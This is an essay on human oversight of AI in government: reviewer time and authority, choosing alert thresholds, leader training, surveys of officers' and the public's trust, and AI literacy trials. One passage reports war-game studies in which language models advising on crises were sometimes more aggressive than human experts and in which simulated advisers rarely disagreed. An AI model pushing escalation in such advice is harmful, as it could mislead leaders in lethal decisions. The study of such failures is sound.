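This doesn't require a new law. M-25-21 already requires testing that reflects expected real-world results, so OMB could clarify that this means testing staff and software together. The European Commission has to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and it could use them to explain how a deployer should show that its reviewers are competent.

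Reviewers also need enough time. ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks a person or other lethal target, with waivers for commanders and an exception for defences that must react faster. This would at least make a fully autonomous attack an exception that someone has to justify. But five seconds is very short. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the Israeli officers who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names would have met the standard. A better rule would base the minimum on tests of how long people need to find most of the errors, and limit how many cases each person handles.

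An officer's authority has to extend beyond single cases. An officer who finds the same fault in five files should be able to suspend the software for all similar claims until someone investigates. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an agency using an AI system to suspend it if it poses a risk, but the agency's own procedures determine whether a junior officer can trigger the suspension.

Finally, reviewers need protection from being penalized for reasonable decisions. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. That would help an official who exposes an unlawful system, but not one who gets a poor appraisal for disagreeing with the software too often.

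Everyday pressure to accept a recommendation can be much milder than a threat of punishment. Allegheny County's workers, for example, needed a supervisor's approval only when they went against a mandatory label. If rejecting a recommendation takes ten minutes of paperwork and accepting it takes one click, a busy officer will accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason in both cases and auditing a random sample of each. Its auditors should judge the officer on the evidence she had at the time, not on how the case turned out.

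## Preparing policymakers and senior leaders

Ministers, generals, legislators and senior civil servants decide what error rate is acceptable and who may override the software. They seldom judge individual AI outputs, but they rely on briefings that AI may have helped to write.

Mistakes by policymakers and senior leaders can be hard to trace. If a minister chooses a bad setting for the software, thousands of errors follow, and each one looks like a mistake by the person who handled the case. A benefits officer who accepts a wrong summary is easier to identify because her name is on the decision.

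### Choosing an alert threshold

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a senior American officer who wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from any strike system without an accountable human. In statistics, precision is the share of a system's alerts that are right, whereas accuracy is the share of all cases it classifies correctly, including the many that raise no alert. A leader who confuses the two can end up with a system that finds almost none of its targets.

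Suppose a minister is responsible for a port that handles 10,000 containers a day, 20 of which hide smuggled weapons. Software scores each container's risk from 0 to 100 and flags those above a threshold that the minister must choose. Searching a container takes an inspector four hours, and inspectors work eight-hour days.

| Each day | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons shipments flagged | 18 | 12 |
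| Weapons shipments missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 200 | 20 |
| Precision | 8% | 38% |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Inspectors needed to search every flagged container | 109 | 16 |

Both settings are more than 95% accurate, but their precision is far below 95%. Software that never raised an alert would be 99.8% accurate, because 9,980 of the 10,000 containers are harmless.

The lower threshold catches six more shipments a day, but it adds 180 false alarms, or 30 for each extra shipment, and requires 93 more inspectors. Engineers can produce these figures, but it is the minister's job to decide whether stopping one more shipment justifies 30 needless searches and the delays they cause.

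The decision also depends on the budget. If the minister picks the lower threshold but has only 50 inspectors, the inspectors can search 100 of the 218 flagged containers. If they choose containers at random, they will find about eight shipments, which is fewer than a team of 16 inspectors would find at the higher threshold. If they start with the highest-scoring containers, they will find about 14. A minister who lowers the threshold without hiring more inspectors could therefore make the port less safe, unless someone tells the inspectors which alerts to check first.

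Even with 109 inspectors, using the lower threshold might not lead to more weapons being found. Inspectors would open 11 harmless containers for every one with weapons, and might start to rush. If they missed a third of the weapons in the containers they searched, they would find 12 shipments, which is no more than a team of 16 careful inspectors would find at the higher threshold.

The daily reports leave out missed shipments, because nobody opens a container that raised no alert. At the higher threshold, searching 100 of those containers at random would find a missed shipment only about 8% of the time. A cheaper test is to send dummy weapons through the port and count how many raise an alert. The minister has to ask for this test, because the port's figures will look good without it.

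### What leaders' courses teach

*Building an AI-ready public workforce*, a brief the OECD published in January 2026, lists what public-sector leaders need to know about AI, including its potential and risks for their organisation, the regulations that apply, and how to govern it and prepare staff for it. The brief also describes courses that governments and training institutes already offer.

| Course provider | Intended for | Format | Subject |
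|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Public Administration, Ireland | Senior managers | Interactive masterclass, in person | AI's strategic potential for policy and services |
| Civil Service Learning, UK | Leaders | Online course | The business value of AI |
| Federal Administrative Academy, Austria | Public employees | Certificate for eight days of training within three years | AI, digital or data topics |
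| National health insurance fund, France | Staff | One hour online, at their own pace | Generative AI, its opportunities and risks |
| European Institute of Public Administration | Digital professionals | Two days, interactive | Complying with the EU AI Act |

The brief reports no measured results for any of these courses, although it calls measuring the impact of training good practice. It says that trainer-led courses work better than self-paced ones, but its source is a British review of management training, not AI courses.

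The two courses for leaders seem to be mainly about what AI can do for an organisation. That helps someone decide whether to buy a system, but a leader also has to set its threshold and pay for the checks. A course could teach this with an exercise like the port example. Participants would choose a threshold under a fixed budget, see how many shipments got through, and choose again for a different port. Comparing their choices with those of colleagues still waiting to take the course would show whether they had learned anything.

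The brief covers public employees but not legislators. Stanford University has run a short AI boot camp for US congressional staff since 2022. Training staff makes sense because they prepare members' questions, but members still have to recognise an evasive answer themselves.

In *Generative AI rollout in government* (2026), Sturdy and Dobson, two former senior British civil servants, describe how they train policymakers to use AI. They report that some participants now start every exercise with a chatbot, while others have barely used one. They teach officials to give the chatbot context, specify its sources and verify what it produces. Above all, they tell officials to think about a problem themselves before asking AI to test their ideas or suggest alternatives. An official who has to brief a minister should write the first draft without AI, because someone who can't explain the issue unaided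 won't cope with the minister's questions.

This advice resembles the judgment-first procedure, which reduced over-reliance in experiments but took extra time. It should also help the minister, who can question the official and find out whether anyone in the room understands the briefing. But Sturdy and Dobson support it only with their experience as trainers and offer no measurements. They also have a commercial interest, since both run coaching businesses and teach courses for a sister company of the journal that published their article.

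Military colleges have a similar gap. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) finds that training in operational art, the skill of turning a war's strategic aims into a coordinated campaign, is not yet systematically designed to teach officers to use AI competently. To reduce automation bias, he proposes planning exercises with simulations, after which officers would have to reflect on how they used the AI's analysis. He has not tested whether these exercises reduce the bias.

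### What senior officers and local officials say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to learn which features of a military AI system make senior officers trust it. The armed forces draw many of their generals and admirals from these colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate several imaginary products whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

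Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army had adopted a new AI technology. The scenarios varied factors such as the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died and soldiers survived, how much it contributed to the mission, and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

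Civilian deaths affected trust most. Trust was 0.31 lower (about 1.2 points on the original scale) at the highest number of deaths than when almost no civilians died. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with people. International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and US regulation raised it almost as much. Whether China, Russia or an ally used the same technology made no clear difference.

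These answers are mostly sensible, and they contradict the idea that officers trust AI automatically. But the scenarios told officers how many civilians had died. A commander deciding whether to use a system would have only an estimate, which might come from the same software.

The experiment is also limited evidence about the "war room" in its title, because the officers rated a technology that army forces use in a war, not advice to leaders about whether to start or escalate one. Lushenko himself presents the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The sample was also small, with nearly 100 officers, and he did not choose them to represent the armed forces.

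A month later he gave the survey to nearly 500 trainee officers across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if these contributed a lot to the mission. A general who sets a policy on AI therefore shouldn't assume that the lieutenants who carry it out share her caution.

The best-known survey of civilian leaders predates ChatGPT. In October 2020, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) surveyed 690 US local officials for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*. Officials who said they used AI more were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, autonomous surgery, facial recognition and military surveillance. Each one-point increase on the 0-to-3 measure of AI use was associated with about a quarter of a point more support for autonomous vehicles on a five-point scale.

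That measure included whether officials used services like Netflix that recommend films or music. Using them doesn't teach anyone to judge a police department's facial recognition, so support among people familiar with AI is not evidence that they understand a particular system. A mayor who asks the office's most enthusiastic AI user to evaluate a purchase may simply get a more favourable report. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* found that in later surveys, from 2022 and 2023, local policymakers expressed a mix of concern, optimism and uncertainty.

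### Leaders in simulated crises

Officers may say that accuracy matters to them but ignore it when they decide. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a war game in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a crisis near Taiwan, in which Chinese boats were crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The teams had to recommend whether to let a new AI defence system choose targets, and whether to let it also fire without a person's approval.

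Some teams were told that the system had assessed threats correctly 70% to 85% of the time in tests, and others were told 95% to 99%. Across 200 boats, the first range would mean 30 to 60 mistakes and the second would mean two to ten. The researchers also varied how well the ship's crew had trained with the system. Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended.

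This is worrying, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With about 24 teams in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more in how often teams chose an option. Also, teams that wanted a person to approve every shot no matter how accurate the system was had no reason to change their advice.

Christopher Whyte, a security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, compared military and policy professionals with and without AI more directly in two simulations. According to the school, participants handled a crisis with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, or with AI that could make decisions itself. Those who had AI as a tool behaved much like people in an ordinary crisis. When AI was in charge of several areas, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence.

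Whether hesitation is a mistake depends on how much time leaders have. Asking for more intelligence would have been right before the military prepared to board the Chinese ship, but it could be fatal when a missile is a minute away. Leaders should therefore rehearse with the system they will actually have, at the speed they will have to use it.

In another of Whyte's experiments, almost 700 emergency and security professionals from four countries dealt with foreign interference in an election. Those who believed that an AI was running the attack doubted their training and acted more slowly, the VCU Wilder School reports. Experience and education made a difference when human hackers had help from AI, but not when the AI was in charge. A small group who thought that AI could replace their whole profession acted recklessly instead.

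In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, Whyte (2025) concludes from this pattern that raising awareness of AI is not enough. He did not randomly assign people's beliefs, so those who expected AI to replace them may have been more reckless anyway. Still, trainers have good reason to avoid telling leaders that AI will soon make their expertise worthless.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, tested whether knowing how advanced a rival's AI is affects how leaders respond to a crisis. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some knew how advanced the rival's AI was and others didn't, but the two groups' first responses did not differ significantly. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI inherently makes crises escalate. The game was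 too small to settle that, and none of the players had AI advice.

Researchers have also put AI in the leaders' place, with conflicting results. In a game about Taiwan at George Mason University in December 2023, the human team kept escalating while the AI played defensively, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than human experts. The models they tested are now old, but *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also found systematic differences between models in simulated nuclear crises. A leader therefore can't assume that AI advice is generally cautious or aggressive, because that depends on the model.

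Leaders also cannot rely on a chatbot to simulate a real debate. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate a discussion among advisers, the advisers rarely disagreed, even when the instructions called for more disagreement. Describing all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their recommendations. Newer models may do better, but a minister who wants to hear the case against a plan should still ask a person who opposes it.

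### Questions to ask about an AI-based claim

A leader can't repeat an analyst's work or inspect a model, but she can ask questions that would expose the most common failures.

| Question | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Which conclusions came from AI, and who compared them with the original documents? | A chatbot's mistake in the format of an analyst's report, as with the Chinese ship |
| How old is the information, and what did the system not have? | Outdated records, as at Minab, or missing context |
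| Out of 100 alerts, how many are right, and how many real cases raise no alert? | A high accuracy figure that hides missed cases, as at the port |
| Did the tests use this version, on cases like ours? | Errors that an update has moved, or that appear only in new conditions |
| How well do staff do alone, the AI alone, and both together? | Reviewers who introduce more mistakes than they correct |
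| How long does a proper check take, and how many does each person do in a day? | Approvals in seconds, as officers described with Lavender |
| Who can stop the system, and how? | A known fault that nobody has the power to fix, as in Robodebt |
| Does another model give the same advice? | Advice that reflects the tendencies of one model |

Asking the AI what information it is missing is no use because, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a language model can't determine whether it lacks important context. The leader's staff should list what the model had access to, then ask someone who knows the subject what else they would expect to see. Staff can also ask a second model and look first at any points where the two disagree, but both models can make the same mistake.

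Nobody has tested whether leaders who ask these questions make better decisions. Staff can also learn to give smooth answers, so a leader should sometimes pick one claim from a briefing and ask to see the document behind it before the meeting ends. If the staff can't produce it, she can postpone the decision or, if it can't wait, decide without relying on that claim.

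## Preparing the public

A minister can send a briefing she doubts back to her staff, but the public's options depend on how a wrong AI output reaches them. Someone who asks a government chatbot a question can ignore the answer. If an official refuses someone's claim after reading an AI summary, the claimant can appeal but can't overrule the official. Even voters who never deal with either system have a say in whether the government should use them.

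### Users, subjects and voters

A carer might ask a benefits chatbot how many hours a week she can work without losing her allowance, and be told 20 when the limit is 16. She can override the answer by reading the official rules or ringing the office, so she needs to know where to find the rules and which answers to check. The work limit is more important to check than the office's opening times, because a mistake about the limit might mean repaying months of allowance, while a wrong opening time wastes only a bus fare. She should also save a copy of the answer in case the agency later asks why she worked too much.

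An applicant whose claim was refused because an AI summary wrongly stated that he had resigned needs to know that software played a part, which facts the decision rested on, and how and by when to appeal. Knowing how a language model works is of little use to him. He can spot the mistake if the refusal letter states that he resigned, because he knows better than any reviewer how he lost his job. But no course on AI will help him find the error in a letter that states only that he does not qualify.

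Voters need to know how often government software makes mistakes compared with the officers who did the work before. Software that wrongly refuses 4% of valid claims is an improvement if officers used to refuse 8% of them, but worse if they refused 2%. Voters also need to know whom the mistakes harm and whether anyone can switch the system off. Their power is slow and indirect, and many doubt that they have any. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports a survey in which only 31% of people felt that the political system gives people like them a say in what government does. Some governments have consulted citizens more directly. In 2024, Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly selected people to discuss the future of AI in the EU.

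### What schools and adult courses teach

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, presented a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The final version (OECD and European Union, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, 2026) lists 19 competences, including the ability to "evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected". This is close to the definition of appropriate reliance because it includes accepting good outputs as well as rejecting bad ones.

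The framework suggests classroom tasks at three levels. Beginners compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught them. At the next level, pupils plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check AI-generated restaurant recommendations against other sources. Advanced pupils check several AI-written interpretations of a historical event and argue for the one they would put in a report. In other lessons, pupils consider when a person should override a self-driving car and whether a task needs AI at all.

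These tasks let pupils find out whether the AI was right, and the restaurant exercise draws on something they know well. But some of the recommended restaurants should be good, or pupils may learn to reject whatever an AI suggests.

The OECD will also test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. According to the AILit Framework's *Shaping Future Success*, the test will cover how pupils assess content made by people and by AI, and how they use AI systems. The test will need to include both correct and wrong AI answers to measure whether pupils trust AI too little as well as too much.

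For adults, the US Department of Labor published a framework in February 2026 with five content areas, including evaluating AI outputs. The department says workers should check facts against trusted sources, look for missing steps and faulty logic, and apply their own expertise. It also suggests comparing AI work with human work, which could show people where AI does better and where it does worse.

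Britain has set the largest target, aiming to train 10 million workers by 2030. In January 2026 the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* announced courses for every adult, some taking less than 20 minutes. People earn a virtual badge for courses that meet Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark*, which includes checking outputs, spotting errors, and deciding when to rely on AI or their own judgement. In FE Week's *AI skills hub risks copy and paste of past failure*, a critic found that the website asked users to pay for some modules within a few clicks, and doubted that it would help people with few digital skills.

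Nearly all of this prepares people to use AI. None of the 19 school competences covers appealing a decision that AI helped to make, and the Department of Labor's five areas all concern people who use AI at work. FutureDotNow's *The AI-embedded Essential Digital Skills Framework*, also British, mentions "algorithmic decisions about you", but only as a reason to be careful about what you share online, which doesn't help someone who has already received a refusal letter. A school could fill the gap with one lesson in which pupils read such a letter, find the factual mistake and write an appeal.

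### Trials of literacy lessons

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a lesson on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. A randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation, and half of the recommendations were wrong.

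| | Brief introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Felt better informed about using ChatGPT wisely (1 to 4) | 2.77 | 3.42 |

The small drop in accepting wrong recommendations could easily be chance, but the rise in rejecting right ones probably was not. Over the eight puzzles, pupils who had read the literacy text misjudged 3.4 recommendations on average, compared with 3.0 for the others. Calculated from the rates, *d′*, which measures how well pupils told right recommendations from wrong ones, was about 0.37 with the text and 0.73 without it. With so few pupils, that doesn't prove the text made them worse at this, but there is no sign that it made them better. The text would have looked like a success if Puppart and Aru had only asked pupils how well informed they felt.

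Rejecting a wrong answer also helped pupils less than one might expect. Of the 69 times they did so and then chose from the remaining options themselves, they found the right answer only 22 times.

Other short lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. In a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. The warning may have helped because people then knew where to expect mistakes.

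Practice may also help, as in the French workshop that Clerc and colleagues studied. Pupils who had not attended scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good ready-made prompt with their own than when they kept it. Pupils who had attended showed no such drop. The untrained pupils lost marks when they doubted a good prompt because they did not know what one had to contain. The workshop group still averaged only 11.4 out of 20 on the science problems, compared with 10.3 for the others.

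Errors are harder to count in ordinary use. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined students' conversations with ChatGPT as they worked on quiz questions. In 14.6% of attempts they ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong, and in about 4% they followed an incorrect one. The researchers concluded that the students did not over-rely on AI, but that conclusion depends on how often ChatGPT was right. If 80% of its suggestions were correct, the students would have made the two errors at similar rates, wrongly ignoring about 18% of correct suggestions and following about 20% of incorrect ones.

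Many programmes don't measure errors. The British government reports its progress as one million courses delivered, and hopes the training will give workers and employers confidence in their new skills. But confidence may be a poor sign of success. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more.

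### What surveys of public trust measure

The OECD's latest trust survey is the broadest recent one. It covered representative samples of adults in 33 member countries and five candidate countries, mostly between September and November 2025, according to *Drivers of trust over time*. New Zealand's sample, for example, had 2,004 people, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026). The survey asked people to think about how government agencies could use AI in the future, and then asked, "how confident are you that they will achieve the following outcomes?" Answers from 6 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10 counted as confident.

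| Outcome | Confident, average of OECD countries |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

About 35% of people were not confident of any of the six outcomes. But up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or did not know, depending on the outcome, and the question was about future uses that most people have not seen. An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, asked about a more specific use of AI, helping to process and approve applications for social programmes. In that survey, 40% thought this would be good for users, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were unsure.

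The polling firm Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain for the charity Nesta. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41% believed AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. The second statement combines two claims, so it doesn't fit the views of someone who thinks AI is dangerous in policing but fine for booking a doctor's appointment.

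The American figures often quoted alongside these measure confidence in how AI is regulated and developed, which is different from trust in the government's own use of it. The Next Web (2026) reports that in a Pew Research Center survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. A person could distrust Congress to regulate AI companies and still trust the local tax office's chatbot.

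Answers also vary by party and region. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. This reversal probably has more to do with who is in office than with any change in the technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

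### Why more trust can mean more mistakes

These surveys ask about "AI" or "government" as a whole, but people can only calibrate their trust to a particular system.

A hypothetical city has two chatbots that each answer 1,000 questions a month. The one for parking permits is right 98% of the time, and the one for housing benefit 70%. Residents act on half of all answers without checking, whether they are right or wrong, so each month they act on 10 wrong answers about parking and 150 about housing. If the city then runs a campaign to build trust in AI, and residents start acting on 80% of answers from both chatbots, they will act on 256 wrong answers a month instead of 160.

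If the city published the two error rates instead, residents might act on 90% of the parking answers and 20% of the housing answers. They would then act on 78 wrong answers a month. Their average reliance would be 55%, close to the original 50%, so a survey about AI in general might miss the improvement.

Some evidence links trust in AI to over-reliance on it. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who over-relied more on a chatbot during a task tended to trust it more afterward (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match). The over-reliance may have caused the trust, rather than the reverse. Students who knew more about programming were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting misleading ones, another sign that knowledge of the subject helps people judge the output.

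People may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The OECD's *Behavioural science* describes Canadian research in which people were most likely to follow financial advice when it came from a human adviser who used AI. Following these advisers more readily makes sense only if their advice is better.

### The dispute over low public trust

Some people think education should address low trust in AI. Defense One reports that some technologists and leaders see Americans' declining trust in AI, compared with that of people in China, as a national security concern, and suggests that training like West Point's might ease that concern. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a hands-on lesson about ChatGPT's limits for 30 high-school students, and hopes that AI literacy will reduce fear and other negative attitudes. Needless distrust can do harm. For example, a carer who refuses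 to use an accurate chatbot may never learn that she qualifies for an allowance.

The OECD's survey seems to support this view. About three in ten people who said they understood AI well enough to explain it were confident of at least five of the six outcomes, compared with about one in ten of those least familiar with it.

Others reply that distrust can be a sound response to bad systems, and that institutions should earn trust by making their systems reliable and their decisions open to appeal. Teaching the benefits of AI would not have helped the Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud. The OECD itself accepts that scepticism may reflect concerns about transparency, control and accountability, and calls for decisions that people can understand and contest.

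The second view has the stronger case. The link between knowledge and optimism is based on people's ratings of their own knowledge, and the Estonian pupils' ratings rose but their choices didn't improve. In the nine-country aircraft experiment, people with moderate knowledge of AI followed its advice most. Optimism among people who feel informed therefore doesn't show that the sceptics are wrong.

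People's view of government matters at least as much as their knowledge of AI. In the OECD's statistical model, people who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people. The gap between people who could explain AI and people who did not know what it was was 0.74. Only 8% of people were unfamiliar with AI, so education can move few people that far. More people could change their view of regulation, since only 42% expected it to be appropriate. Neither figure proves a cause, because people who like their government may answer every question about it more favourably.

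People can be both excited and worried about AI. According to Defense One, West Point cadets were about twice as likely as the public to worry about dangerous consequences of AI, but they were also more likely to find it exciting (79.5% against 61.6%). A training programme that tried to remove the worry might also take away people's reason to check the AI's output.

The consultancy BCG argues, based on its own survey of citizens, that people trust government more when they can ask for human review and see public reports and independent audits of AI systems. But a safeguard could reassure people even if it doesn't work, which was Green's objection to human oversight. An agency therefore has to publish how many mistakes its safeguards find, which appeals alone won't reveal.

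Suppose an agency refuses 3,000 claims a year, 200 people appeal, and 60 of them win. On that evidence, 2% of refusals were wrong. An independent auditor rereads 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds that 15 were wrong, or 5%. That implies about 150 wrongful refusals in all, so about 90 people never got what they were owed. Teaching claimants how to appeal would help some of them. The agency could help more of them by working out what the 15 mistakes had in common, such as an applicant with two jobs, and reopening every similar case without waiting for anyone to appeal.
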